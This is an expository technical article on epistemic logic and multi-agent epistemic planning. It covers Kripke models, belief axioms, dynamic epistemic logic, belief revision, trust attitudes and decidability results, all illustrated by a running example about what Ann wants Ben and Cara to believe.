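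The planner may also be unsure which world is actual. For example, Ann may not know whether her sister told Cara yesterday. The model then needs another world in which her sister did, with arrows for Ann between it and $w_1$. A plan that Ann can rely on must make the goal true in both worlds, so she should aim for $K_a$ followed by the whole goal.

### What the axioms do to a plan

So far the arrows can run anywhere. Logicians restrict them by adopting axioms, which are general principles about belief or knowledge. The axioms D, T, 4 and 5 each correspond to a property of the arrows.

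| Axiom | Formula | Property of the arrows | Effect on plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $B_i(\varphi \to \psi) \to (B_i\varphi \to B_i\psi)$ | none needed | Ann can give Ben the premises and leave the conclusion to him |
| D | $B_i\varphi \to \neg B_i\neg\varphi$ | serial: every world has an arrow leading out | no plan can make Ben believe both $p$ and $\neg p$ |
| T | $K_i\varphi \to \varphi$ | reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself | Ben can know $p$ only if $p$ is true |
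| 4 | $B_i\varphi \to B_iB_i\varphi$ | transitive: two arrows in a row imply a direct one | if Ben believes $p$, he believes that he does |
| 5 | $\neg B_i\varphi \to B_i\neg B_i\varphi$ | Euclidean: if $x$ has arrows to $y$ and $z$, then $y$ has one to $z$ | if Ben doesn't believe $p$, he believes that he doesn't |

The usual logic of belief, KD45, takes its name from its axioms. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has the axioms K, T and 5, from which 4 follows. In S5 the arrows sort the worlds into groups, and the agent can't tell apart worlds in the same group.

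T holds for knowledge but not for belief. Suppose Ann has turned the job down and wants to trick Ben. She can achieve $B_b p$ by lying, but nothing she says will achieve $K_b p$, because that requires $p$ to be true, so she would have to take the job after all. Ann's original goal also has to use belief, because T prevents $K_b p$ and $K_c \neg K_b p$ from both being true, while $B_b p$ and $B_c \neg B_b p$ can both be true. Cara can be wrong because she has no arrow from $u$ back to $u$.

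Without D, an agent could have no arrows and so consider no world possible. Such an agent believes every formula, because there is no world it considers possible where the formula is false. A planner could then achieve the goal $B_b p$ by contradicting Ben until he considers no world possible. Ben would count as believing both that Ann is leaving and that she is staying.

Under axioms D, 4 and 5, "Ben believes that Ben believes $p$" is equivalent to "Ben believes $p$". If Ben believes $p$, then by 4 he believes that he believes it. If he doesn't, then by 5 he believes that he doesn't, and by D he can't also believe that he does. A planner can therefore shorten $B_bB_b p$ to $B_b p$. It can't shorten $B_cB_b p$ this way, because the two operators refer to different people's beliefs.

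Axiom 5 is also why Ann's goal needs a third world. With only $w_1$ and $w_2$, Ben would have to believe $p$ in the actual world $w_1$, and Cara would have to think she was in $w_2$, where Ben was undecided. Ben would then have arrows from $w_2$ to both worlds, so by axiom 5 he would also have an arrow from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and would no longer believe $p$ at $w_1$.

Philosophers dispute both 4 and 5. Timothy Williamson argues against 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation, while Hintikka accepted 4 and rejected 5. Many computer scientists adopt both because they are modelling agents who reason perfectly about their own information. Adopting 5 creates a problem for social planning. Ann may well be counting on the question never crossing Cara's mind, but under 5, if Cara has no belief about whether Ann is leaving, she is aware that she has none.

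A planner that uses $K$ and $B$ together can run into a further problem if it assumes that people believe what they know, $K_i\varphi \to B_i\varphi$. Suppose Cara believes that she knows $\varphi$, but doesn't know it. By 5 for knowledge, she knows that she doesn't know it, so she also believes that she doesn't, and by D she can't believe both. So nobody can ever wrongly believe that they know something. If people who believe something also believe that they know it, $B_i\varphi \to B_iK_i\varphi$, then belief and knowledge become the same thing and no agent can be deceived. Dropping any one of these four assumptions keeps belief and knowledge distinct. Dropping 5 for knowledge seems best for a planner meant to handle deception, because it also lets Cara be sure that she knows something false.

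### Knowing whether, and what groups believe

Ann may want Ben to find out whether the landlord will agree to end her lease early, although she doesn't know herself. If $q$ is "the landlord agrees", her goal is $K_b q \vee K_b\neg q$, meaning that Ben knows whether $q$. She can pursue it by sending him to ask. The similar-looking $K_b(q \vee \neg q)$ is already true, so it is useless as a goal. The planner in *What you get is what you see* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2019) is based on knowing whether. An agent "sees" $q$ if it knows whether $q$, and knows $q$ if it sees $q$ and $q$ is true.

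Three further operators describe a group $G$:

| Notion | Meaning | Which arrows to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief, $E_G\varphi$ | everyone in $G$ believes $\varphi$ | one arrow of any member |
| Distributed belief, $D_G\varphi$ | $\varphi$ follows from what the members believe between them | one arrow that all members have in common |
| Common belief, $C_G\varphi$ | everyone believes $\varphi$, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end | any number of arrows in a row, of any members |

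Shared, distributed and common knowledge work in the same way with the arrows for knowledge.

Distributed knowledge matters when an agent wants to keep a secret. Suppose Cara knows that Ann will be out of the country from the day her lease ends, and a neighbour knows that the lease ends in June. Neither knows that Ann is leaving in June, but they have distributed knowledge of it and could work it out in one conversation. To guard against this, Ann needs a goal of the form $\neg D_G\varphi$. Distributed belief is harder to handle, because members of a group can contradict each other. If one believes that a number is 1 and the other that it is 2, they have no arrows in common, and the group would count as believing everything. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, avoid this by leaving out conflicting beliefs when they pool the members'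 beliefs.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the muddy children puzzle to explain the difference between shared and common knowledge. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons likewise, and both say yes the second time. Both already knew that somebody was muddy, but neither knew that the other knew until their father announced it. Telling each child privately would not have helped. With $k$ muddy children, they need $k$ layers of "everyone knows that" to work out that they are muddy.

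Some plans require every layer of nested belief. Two generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so each attacks only if he is sure that the other will. Suppose this rule is common belief. If general A attacks, he believes that B will attack. He also believes that B will attack only if B believes that A will, so A believes that B believes that A will attack, and the same reasoning applies at every further layer. A joint attack therefore requires a common belief that both will attack.

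The generals want a guarantee that they will attack together, which requires common knowledge, but they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Halpern and Moses show that no number of messages is enough. If some number were enough, whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other would have to attack even if it didn't arrive, so the last message is unnecessary. Removing messages one at a time leaves a plan with none, under which B must attack without ever having heard of the attack. Meeting face to face would solve the problem, because each would see the other hear the proposal.

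Common belief is easier to reach than common knowledge because agents don't have to rule out every mishap. In the 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues, a box holds the number 2, and agents $a$ and $b$ can look inside only one at a time. Each can see when the other is looking. The goal is a common belief that the number is below 3. In their plan, $a$ looks and steps back, a hidden agent subtracts 1, and then $b$ looks. Now $a$ believes that the number is 2, $b$ believes that it is 1, and each assumes that the other saw the same number. Both are wrong about what the other believes, and $a$ is wrong about the number. But both believe that it is below 3, that the other believes this, and so on at every level. They never have common knowledge because they look at different times and the number might have changed in between.

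Even if every member of a group obeys KD45, the group's common belief keeps D and 4 but loses 5. Suppose Ben thinks that he and Cara have settled on dinner at eight, while Cara knows that it is at seven. "Dinner is at eight" isn't a common belief, so 5 would require them to commonly believe that it isn't one. They don't, because Ben thinks it is. Ågotnes (2026), in *Common Belief Revisited*, proved which axioms replace 5. One is $C(C\varphi \to \varphi)$, a common belief that whatever the group commonly believes is true. The other changes with the number of agents, so no single list of axioms describes common belief in groups of every size.

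### Agents who believe every consequence

Every agent in a Kripke model believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. If $\psi$ follows from $\varphi$, then $\psi$ is true in every world where $\varphi$ is true, including every world the agent considers possible. Critics call this logical omniscience, and it is the main objection to epistemic logic as an account of real people. In such a model, an agent who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win. Hintikka pointed out in 1962 that someone may know one thing and fail to see that another follows from it. Giving up axiom K wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) explains that omniscience also includes closure under logical equivalence, conjunction and disjunction.

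Assuming omniscience can lead a planner to make two kinds of mistakes. If Ann needs Ben to believe something complicated, the planner may have her mention a few premises and treat the goal as achieved. If she needs Cara not to believe something, the planner will reject any plan that leaves Cara with enough clues to work it out, even if no real person would work it out.

One reply is awareness logic, which Fagin and Halpern introduced in 1987. It treats the ordinary operator as implicit knowledge, meaning everything that follows from the agent's information. Explicit knowledge also requires the agent to be aware of the formula, and an agent can be aware of a formula without being aware of its consequences. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) develops a version in which explicit knowledge keeps T and 4 but loses 5, so an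 agent can fail to know something without explicitly knowing that it doesn't.

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, starts from beliefs instead of worlds. Each agent has a belief base, which is a set of formulas. An agent explicitly believes the formulas in its base, and implicitly believes whatever is true in every situation that fits both the base and the agents' common ground, the information they all take for granted. The belief bases also determine the arrows, which are given without explanation in a Kripke model. Ben considers a situation possible if everything in his base is true there.

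Lorini's example, with two agents and two facts, fits Ann and Ben after their talk. Let $p$ again be "Ann is leaving" and let $q$ be "Ann is giving up her flat". Ben's base is $\{p\}$. Ann's is $\{p, E_b p\}$, where $E_b p$ now means that Ben explicitly believes $p$. Their common ground contains $p \to q$. Both then implicitly believe $q$, and Ann implicitly believes that Ben implicitly believes it. But $q$ isn't in Ben's base, so he doesn't explicitly believe it. So if Ann wants him to look for a new tenant, she should tell him she is giving up her flat.

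Explicit belief in this sense has the opposite problem, because it depends on exact wording. If Ben's base contains $p \wedge q$ as one formula, he doesn't explicitly believe $p$. Real people draw some conclusions but not all. Planners that work with belief bases can use both notions, and a cautious one would require that Ben believe the news explicitly and that Cara not believe it even implicitly. The plan would then work even if Ben drew no conclusions and Cara drew every one she could. However, if Ann has left packing boxes in the hall, the planner may find no plan, even though the real Cara would walk past them without inferring the news.

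## How an action changes beliefs

When Ann tells Ben the news while Cara is at the shop, the model gains the world $u$, in which Ben has heard and Cara has noticed nothing. A planner needs a rule that produces such worlds from any epistemic state and any action, and dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) has one. Jan Plaza worked out the case of public announcements in 1989, and in 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki extended it to actions that some agents see only in part or miss altogether. They described an action with an event model, which is much like a Kripke model but has events instead of worlds.

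### Event models and the product update

As Burigana and Fabiano (2026), in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, define it, an event model has four parts:

- a finite, non-empty set $E$ of events;
- for each agent $i$, a relation $Q_i$, where an arrow from $e$ to $f$ means that when $e$ happens, the agent considers it possible that $f$ is happening;
- for each event a precondition $\text{pre}(e)$, a formula that must be true for the event to happen;
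- for each event and each atom $q$ a postcondition $\text{post}(e,q)$, a formula whose truth beforehand settles whether $q$ is true afterwards.

If an event doesn't affect $q$, its postcondition for $q$ is just $q$. One event is marked as the one that actually happens.

The product update combines this with an epistemic state. Its new worlds are pairs of an old world and an event whose precondition held there:

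$$W' = \{(w,e) : (M,w) \models \text{pre}(e)\}$$

An agent has an arrow between two pairs if it had an arrow between the worlds and has one between the events:

$$(w,e)\,R'_i\,(v,f) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad w R_i v \text{ and } e Q_i f$$

An atom $q$ is true at $(w,e)$ exactly when $\text{post}(e,q)$ was true at $w$. The new actual world pairs the old actual world with the actual event. The condition on arrows means that people combine what they thought before with what they noticed. Ben considers a new situation possible only if the event that produced it fits what he saw and he hadn't already ruled out the world it came from.

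### Telling Ben while Cara is out

The model of Ann's conversation with Ben has two events. In $e$, Ben hears the news, and the precondition is $p$, "Ann is leaving". In nil, nothing happens, and the precondition is always true. Neither event changes any facts. Ann and Ben can tell the events apart, so each of them has an arrow from each event to itself. Cara thinks nothing is happening in either case, so her arrows from both events lead to nil.

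The old model has two worlds: $w_1$, where Ann is leaving, and $w_2$, where she is staying. Combining them with the two events gives four pairs, but $(w_2,e)$ is excluded because $p$ is false at $w_2$, so the new model has three worlds.

| World | Situation | Ann's arrows lead to | Ben's arrows lead to | Cara's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(w_1,e)$, actual | Ann is leaving, Ben has heard | itself | itself | $(w_1,\text{nil})$ and $(w_2,\text{nil})$ |
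| $(w_1,\text{nil})$ | Ann is leaving, nobody has said so | itself | both nil worlds | both nil worlds |
| $(w_2,\text{nil})$ | Ann is staying | itself | both nil worlds | both nil worlds |

The actual world $(w_1,e)$ is the world $u$. Ben used to have arrows from $w_1$ to both old worlds, but his only arrow from $e$ leads back to $e$, and $(w_2,e)$ doesn't exist.

All three parts of Ann's goal are true there. $B_b p$ holds because $p$ is true at the only world Ben considers possible. The two parts about Cara were true before Ann spoke and remain true, because Cara's arrows lead to copies of the old worlds, so her beliefs have not changed.

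Cara has no arrow from the actual world back to itself, so her attitude is belief rather than knowledge. Her arrows are still serial, transitive and Euclidean, as KD45 requires. Burigana and Fabiano point out the same change in an example where one agent moves a block while two others aren't looking. The state satisfies S5 before the move but only KD45 afterwards.

*Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) sets out a version of DEL for knowledge, in which an agent's arrows have to sort events into groups that the agent can't tell apart. An agent with an arrow from $e$ to nil must then also have one from $e$ to $e$. In the paper's example, Bob can't tell whether Anne has read a letter, so he has to allow for the possibility that she has. Cara would be in Bob's position if she saw Ann take Ben into the kitchen. She would then have arrows from $(w_1,e)$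 to all three worlds, including $(w_1,e)$ itself, where Ben believes the news. She still wouldn't believe that Ann is leaving, but she would no longer believe that Ben has no view. The kitchen plan therefore achieves the first two parts of the goal but not the last.

### Worlds that make no difference

Suppose Ann, still alone with Ben, tells him $p$ again. The event $e$ can happen in the two worlds where $p$ is true and nil can happen in all three, so the update produces five worlds. Only three can be reached by following arrows from the actual world. Ann's and Ben's arrows from the actual world lead back to it. Cara's lead to the two worlds where nothing happened either time, and every arrow from those two leads to one of them. In the other two worlds, Ann spoke on just one of the two occasions. Nobody considers these worlds possible, or thinks that anyone else does, and so on at any depth,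 so they can't affect the truth of any formula at the actual world.

The three reachable worlds have the same facts and arrows as the three worlds before the repetition, as they should, because Ben has learned nothing new. But without pruning, $k$ tellings leave $2^k + 1$ worlds. After twenty tellings the model has 1,048,577 worlds, of which only three are reachable.

Surplus worlds can also be reachable. In the letter example, Anne's first chance to read leaves four worlds, because the letter says either $p$ or $\neg p$ and Anne has either read it or not. If Anne then gets a second chance, and Bob again doesn't know whether she takes it, the update gives eight worlds, all of which Bob considers possible. In three of these, $p$ is true and Anne knows it, because she read the letter the first time, the second time or both times. The same formulas are true in all three worlds, although their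 histories differ.

Logicians make this precise with bisimulation. A bisimulation pairs worlds that agree on every atom, and if an agent has an arrow from one world in a pair to a world $w$, it also has an arrow from the other to a world paired with $w$. Two finite epistemic states make the same formulas true exactly when a bisimulation pairs their actual worlds. A planner can therefore merge the three worlds where Anne knows $p$, merge the three where she knows $\neg p$, and continue with four worlds instead of eight.

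Shrinking saves time at every later step, because each surplus world would otherwise multiply again. It also helps the planner detect when it has returned to a situation it has already explored, as it does after the second telling. Fabiano's doctoral thesis, *Planning while Believing to Know*, instead replaces Kripke models with "possibilities". A possibility gives each fact a truth value and each agent a set of further possibilities, so bisimilar worlds count as the same possibility.

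### Who notices what

The simplest event model has a single event, with an arrow from that event to itself for every agent. It represents a public announcement, such as Ann giving the news to the whole living room. The announcement deletes every world where it is false, and the facts that hold in all the remaining worlds become common knowledge, since nobody considers it possible that anyone missed the announcement.

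A sensing action needs one event for each thing the agent might find out. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a locked box with a coin inside. Agent A has the key. She wants to know which side of the coin is up, and she wants B to know that she knows and C to remain unaware of all this. Peeking has three events: A sees heads, A sees tails, and nothing happens. A can tell them all apart. B watches A peek but can't see the coin, so he can't tell the first two events apart. C is looking elsewhere, so all of C's arrows lead to the event where nothing happens. Peeking turns the two starting worlds into four. B now knows that A knows which side is up, but doesn't know it himself, and C believes that nobody has looked. A planner can't tell in advance which side A will see, so Burigana and Fabiano let the planner mark both the heads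 and the tails event as actual. The goal must then hold in every world that results from a marked event.

A physical action changes facts as well. Suppose that while Cara is out, Ann moves her passport from the hall drawer to her bag, and let $d$ be "the passport is in the drawer". The precondition of the move is $d$, and its postcondition makes $d$ false. In the actual new world $d$ is false, but Cara's arrows lead to worlds where nothing happened and $d$ is still true. Cara was wrong only about Ben after the conversation, but now she is also wrong about the drawer.

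Writing out events and arrows for every action and every combination of bystanders takes a lot of work. Baral and colleagues designed a language, mA+, that spares modellers most of it, and Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2019) renamed it mA\*. An action in mA\* is physical, a sensing action or an announcement. The modeller states its effect and who notices it under which conditions, for example:

`tell announces leaving`

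`Cara observes tell if at_home(Cara)`

Each agent is a full observer, a partial observer (like B, who sees A peek at the coin but doesn't see the coin) or oblivious. Physical actions have no partial observers. These roles determine the arrows.

Who notices an action depends on facts that an agent can change beforehand. A's plan for the coin is to distract C, signal B to look at the box, open it, and then peek. A has to distract C before opening the box, or C would see it open. Similarly, sending Cara out for milk keeps her from noticing what Ann does next. Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, compares this approach with planners that need a full list of the beliefs each action changes, and notes that people easily leave some nested beliefs out of such lists.

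mA\* is convenient because it assumes that everyone who notices an action also knows who else has noticed it and who hasn't. Suppose Cara comes back for her purse and hears the whole conversation through the door. Modelling this takes a third event, in which Cara overhears. Cara's arrow from this event leads back to it, but Ann's and Ben's arrows lead to $e$, the event where Cara is oblivious. In the resulting state Cara believes the news and Ann believes that Cara doesn't, so Ann would think her plan had worked. Event models can describe this case, but mA\* can't. Burigana and Fabiano's language, written for the epistemic track of the 2026 International Planning Competition, lets modellers define further kinds of observer and the events those observers consider possible.

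### Lies, and beliefs that leave no possible world

Now suppose Ann has turned the job down but wants Ben to believe that she took it. The actual world is $w_2$. Besides $e$, in which Ann's news is true, there is an event "lie" with the precondition $\neg p$. Ann can tell the two apart. Ben believes what he hears, so his arrows from both events lead to $e$.

If Ben has no view beforehand, he believes the lie. The new actual world is $(w_2,\text{lie})$, and Ben's only arrow from it leads to $(w_1,e)$, where Ann is leaving and believes that she is. He is now wrong about both Ann's plans and her beliefs.

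If Ben already believes that Ann is staying, his only arrow from $w_2$ leads to $w_2$. After the lie, his only arrow could lead to $(w_2,e)$, but that world doesn't exist because $p$ is false at $w_2$. He then considers no world possible, which violates axiom D, and he counts as believing everything, so a planner would treat any lie, however absurd, as a success.

True statements can have the same effect. After Ann's secret conversation, Cara comes home and Ben lets slip that he has heard the news. His announcement, $B_b p$, is true at $(w_1,e)$ but false at the only two worlds Cara considered possible, so she is left with none. She then counts as believing that Ben has no view, even though he has just told her that he does. Any plan that gives someone a false belief risks this when the person later encounters the truth.

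Baral and colleagues avoided the problem in the first version of their language by assuming that agents tell the truth and by leaving out any sensing or announcement that corrects a false belief. Fabiano describes their later repair, which removes the observers' incorrect beliefs before applying the action. That would solve the problem in Cara's case but not in the case of Ann's lie, because Ben correctly believes that she is staying, so there is no incorrect belief to remove.

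### Revising beliefs at every level

A more general remedy is to change beliefs as little as the new information allows. Research on belief change distinguishes revision, which is for learning something about a world that hasn't changed, from update, which is for when the world itself has changed. Suppose Ben believes that Ann's desk and chair are either both in her flat or both gone. If he learns that the desk is there, he should conclude that the chair is too, but if he learns that somebody has just carried it in, he should conclude nothing about the chair. Revision selects the situations fitting the new information that are closest to any he thought possible. Update takes each situation he thought possible and changes it just enough to fit.

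Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change*, built a planner, MEPK, that does both for nested beliefs in KD45. It describes a situation with a formula instead of a Kripke model. The main ingredient is

$$\nabla_b\{\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n\},$$

which means that Ben considers each of the listed formulas possible and believes that at least one of them is true. If he has no view on the news, this is $\nabla_b\{p,\neg p\}$. Lists can nest, so Cara's state of mind after Ann's secret conversation is

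$$\nabla_c\{\,p\wedge\nabla_b\{p,\neg p\},\;\; \neg p\wedge\nabla_b\{p,\neg p\}\,\}.$$

When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, MEPK's revision keeps the possibilities on the agent's list that are consistent with it. If there are none, it revises each possibility separately, which means revising the next agent's list inside it, and so on down to plain facts. When Ben lets slip that he believes the news, neither of Cara's possibilities fits. Changing Ben's list inside each of them gives

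$$\nabla_c\{\,p\wedge\nabla_b\{p\},\;\; \neg p\wedge\nabla_b\{p\}\,\}.$$

Cara now believes that Ben believes the news, but she has no view on whether he is right. Huang and colleagues prove that the changed beliefs always include the new information and are always consistent, so nobody ends up believing everything.

The guarantee also means that listeners in MEPK accept whatever an action is supposed to make them believe, unless the modeller writes scepticism into the action. MEPK uses revision only after sensing. For speech it uses update, as it does for physical moves. If a friend tells Ben that the desk is in the flat, MEPK changes his beliefs as if somebody had just carried it in, so he concludes nothing about the chair. A modeller can prevent this by declaring that the desk and chair always go together, but such declarations must be permanent facts that are common knowledge.

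MEPK also can't represent common knowledge in general. When one agent tells another something, the modeller has to approximate the resulting common knowledge by writing out a few layers of belief, such as "each believes it" and "each believes that the other does". For this reason Huang and colleagues left out the muddy children puzzle, which depends on a public announcement.

In the test problems, agents search rooms for boxes and tell each other what they find, or share secrets that only those nearby can hear. MEPK's plans can branch. In one problem, two agents are in the middle of three rooms, each looking for a different box. The plan sends agent 1 left to look for its own box. If the box is there, agent 2 goes right to look for the other. If not, agent 1's box must be in the right-hand room, so agent 1 checks whether agent 2's box is on the left and reports back. Huang and colleagues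 compared MEPK with planners by Kominis and Geffner and by Muise and colleagues, both of which translate the problem for an ordinary classical planner. Times are in seconds, and a dash means that the planner's designers had not encoded the problem.

| Problem | MEPK | Kominis and Geffner | Muise and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 boxes, 4 rooms | 0.14 | 0.05 | – |
| 3 boxes, 4 rooms | 1.83 | 27.87 | – |
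| 4 boxes, 4 rooms | 76.63 | 2,115.98 | – |
| Corridor, 3 agents | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Corridor, 3 agents, beliefs nested 3 deep | 0.04 | – | 0.37 |
| Corridor, 7 agents | 13.88 | – | 0.20 |
| Grapevine, 4 agents, beliefs nested 2 deep | 0.14 | – | 1.82 |

Huang and colleagues write that MEPK is faster overall except in the corridor with seven agents, but in their figures Kominis and Geffner's planner is also faster on two small problems. MEPK saves time by skipping the translation, which takes up nearly all of the other planners' time on the larger problems, but its search is slower. On the problem with four boxes, it searches for 76.56 seconds, against 2.09 for Kominis and Geffner's planner. Deeper nesting adds little time on these problems, and Grapevine with four agents takes 0.09 seconds at depth 1 and 0.34 at depth 4. More sensing actions add a great deal. In a card game where players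 ask each other about their cards, MEPK takes 0.02 seconds for four players, who have 48 possible questions, and 28 seconds for five, who have 100.

### Ranking what is plausible

Another remedy keeps the possible worlds but ranks them for each agent by plausibility. An agent then believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds it hasn't ruled out. Suppose Ben believes that Ann is staying, but only because he ranks $w_2$ above $w_1$. When she says that she is leaving, the update moves the worlds where she is leaving to the top. Ben now believes her, but he still considers $w_2$ possible and can return to it if he finds out that she lied. If he had ruled out $w_1$, there would be no world to move up, and he would go on believing that she is staying.

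Events can also be ranked by plausibility. While Cara is at the shop, she thinks it most plausible that nothing is happening at home, but she doesn't exclude a private conversation, so she keeps a low-ranked arrow to $(w_1,e)$. When Ben lets slip that he has heard, his remark rules out the two worlds she ranked higher, and she concludes that Ann told him and that the news is true. Under MEPK, she would have no view on whether the news is true.

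The drawback is that the model must keep every event that somebody may later discover, so it can discard fewer worlds. Somebody also has to supply the plausibility rankings, and different rankings can lead an agent to different conclusions from the same remark. For example, Cara's conclusion depends on whether she finds it more plausible that Ben misheard something or that Ann confided in him. Fabiano mentions plausibility as a possible extension to the thesis's planner, which so far relies on trust.

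### Trust and stubbornness

In a public announcement, everyone believes the speaker. Fabiano's thesis instead gives each listener an attitude towards each speaker, and this attitude can depend on the circumstances. Doubtful and impassive listeners notice that an announcement is taking place but don't learn what is being announced.

| Listener | View of the statement afterwards | What the listener thinks the speaker believes |
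|---|---|---|
| Trustful | believes it | that it is true |
| Mistrustful | believes the opposite | that it is false |
| Stubborn | unchanged | that it is true |
| Doubtful | has no view | one or the other |
| Impassive | unchanged | one or the other |

In one of Fabiano's examples, a speaker who knows that a coin is heads up announces tails. A trustful listener wrongly believes that it is tails, while a mistrustful one correctly believes that it is heads. A planner can exploit this. If Ben mistrusts Ann, for example, she can get him to believe the news by denying it. A stubborn listener is like the sheep in the crow's double bluff, which kept its own opinion of the jewel and concluded only that the crow overvalued it.

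These listeners never run out of possible worlds, because Fabiano's rule changes the announced fact in worlds where it is false, whereas the product update deletes those worlds. If Ben trusts Ann and believes that she is staying, her announcement that she is leaving turns his world where she stays into one where she leaves. But this loses information in the same way as MEPK's treatment of speech. Suppose Ben has no view on whether Ann is leaving but believes that if she is, she will give up her flat. He considers two worlds possible, one where she leaves and gives up the flat, and one where she stays and keeps it. After her announcement, the product update deletes the second world, and he concludes that the flat will be free. Fabiano's rule turns the second world into one where she leaves and keeps the flat, so Ben can't draw that conclusion.

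An announcement can concern only one fact at a time. Everyone also knows everyone else's attitudes, so Ann can't plan for the possibility that Ben only pretends to trust her. The mistrustful attitude oversimplifies distrust, since a person who doubts a speaker often just ignores what they say. Fabiano acknowledges that the labels don't capture every nuance of the attitudes they are named after.

Fabiano proves that the rule gives each kind of listener the intended beliefs, including beliefs about the other listeners, and implements the rule in a planner called EFP. Muise and colleagues' planner can handle the same problems if the modeller puts a little more work into describing them. Fabiano reports that their planner is faster than EFP as long as beliefs aren't nested too deeply.

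## What the full logic makes undecidable, and what planners manage

EFP and other planners that work directly on epistemic states all face the plan existence problem, which is whether any sequence of the available actions leads from the initial epistemic state to one where the goal is true. In classical planning, a program can always solve this problem given enough time, because the number of states is finite. It can check every reachable state and, if none satisfies the goal, report that no plan exists. In epistemic planning, the program may never run out of new states to check, however few fluents there are.

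### States that grow without limit

The two generals show how this happens. Let $p$ be "general A wants to attack". A knows whether $p$ is true and B doesn't. The only other facts are about where the messenger is: with A, with B or in enemy hands. These facts can combine in six ways, so a classical planner would have at most six states to visit. There are two actions. A can send the messenger to B with the news that $p$, and B can send him back to confirm. The enemy may catch him on any trip, and the general who sent him won't find out.

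Before the first trip the model has two worlds, one where A wants to attack and one where A doesn't. Each time the messenger gets through, the update adds a world where the enemy caught him on that trip, because the sender can't rule that out. After twenty successful trips there are 22 worlds. In twenty of them A wants to attack and the enemy has the messenger, but a planner can't merge them because the generals know different things in each. If the enemy caught the messenger on his first trip, B doesn't know $p$. If it happened on his second, B knows $p$, but A doesn't know that B does. If it happened on his third, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that A knows it. Pruning and merging kept Ann's repeated conversation with Ben down to three worlds, but they don't remove any worlds here.

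A program can still try every plan of one action, then every plan of two, and so on. If a plan exists, the program will eventually find one. If none exists, it may run forever, because each longer plan can lead to a state the program hasn't reached before. In the generals' case, a person can see that every further trip only adds a link to the same chain, and stop. But no program can always stop with the right answer for every epistemic planning problem, so computer scientists call plan existence undecidable in general.

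### How simple the conditions must be

Whether a class of planning problems is decidable depends largely on the conditions attached to the actions. Ann can tell Ben that she is leaving if it is true, so her precondition is $p$, which has modal depth 0. Ben can honestly pass the news on only if he believes it, so his precondition is $B_b p$, with depth 1. If Ann will ask Ben to help her pack only once she believes that he believes the news, her precondition is $B_aB_b p$, with depth 2. Postconditions have a depth too. When Ann moves her passport, the new facts don't depend on anyone's beliefs, so the postconditions are propositional (depth 0), meaning they contain no belief operators. Bolander writes $T(m,n)$ for the class of problems whose preconditions have depth at most $m$ and whose postconditions have depth at most $n$, with $n=-1$ if the actions change no facts.

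Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that plan existence is undecidable for several agents. Guillaume Aucher and Bolander showed in 2013 that two agents are enough, even if the actions change only what the agents know. In *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning* (2016), Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber proved undecidability using only preconditions of modal depth 2 and no postconditions. In 2018 Sébastien Lê Cong, Sophie Pinchinat and François Schwarzentruber reduced the depth of the preconditions to 1, though their proof uses actions that change facts. Their undecidable problems have two agents, six atoms and a single action, so the planner only has to decide how many times to repeat it.

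Quan Yu, Ximing Wen and Yongmei Liu showed in 2013 that a program can always decide whether a plan exists if preconditions and postconditions are both propositional. This left one case open, $T(1,-1)$, where preconditions have depth 1 and actions change no facts. In April 2026 Achilleos proved that it is undecidable as well.

| Preconditions | Postconditions | Agents | Plan existence | Proved by |
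|---|---|---|---|---|
| any depth | yes | several | undecidable | Bolander and Andersen, 2011 |
| any depth | none | two or more | undecidable | Aucher and Bolander, 2013 |
| depth 2 | none | several | undecidable | Charrier and colleagues |
| depth 1 | propositional | two or more | undecidable | Lê Cong and colleagues, 2018 |
| depth 1 | none | two or more | undecidable | Achilleos |
| depth 1 | none | one, without axiom 5 | undecidable | Achilleos |
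| depth 1 | none | one, with axiom 5 | decidable, NP-complete | Achilleos |
| propositional | propositional | any number | decidable | Yu and colleagues, 2013 |
| propositional | none | any number | decidable, PSPACE-complete | Charrier and colleagues |

Unlimited growth doesn't by itself make a problem undecidable. The generals' actions, for example, have propositional preconditions and postconditions, so whether an event can happen in a world depends only on the facts in that world. The states may grow forever, but they grow so regularly that a finite description can cover all of them. If the actions also change no facts, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as in classical planning.

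Once preconditions have depth 1, whether an event can happen in a world also depends on the arrows leading out of that world, and those arrows depend on every earlier action. Even simple social planning needs preconditions of this depth, for example to say that Ben can vouch for the news only if he believes it, or that Cara will go to the shop only if she believes the milk has run out.

Planning is much easier when there is only one agent and it obeys axiom 5, meaning that it is aware of what it doesn't know. If the agent's arrows obey S5, two worlds with the same facts are equivalent, so a planner can merge them and describe the state as a set of combinations of facts. Actions that change no facts can only delete members of this set. Every useful action deletes at least one, so a plan never needs more actions than there were worlds at the start. A program can guess such a plan and check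 it quickly, which puts the problem in NP.

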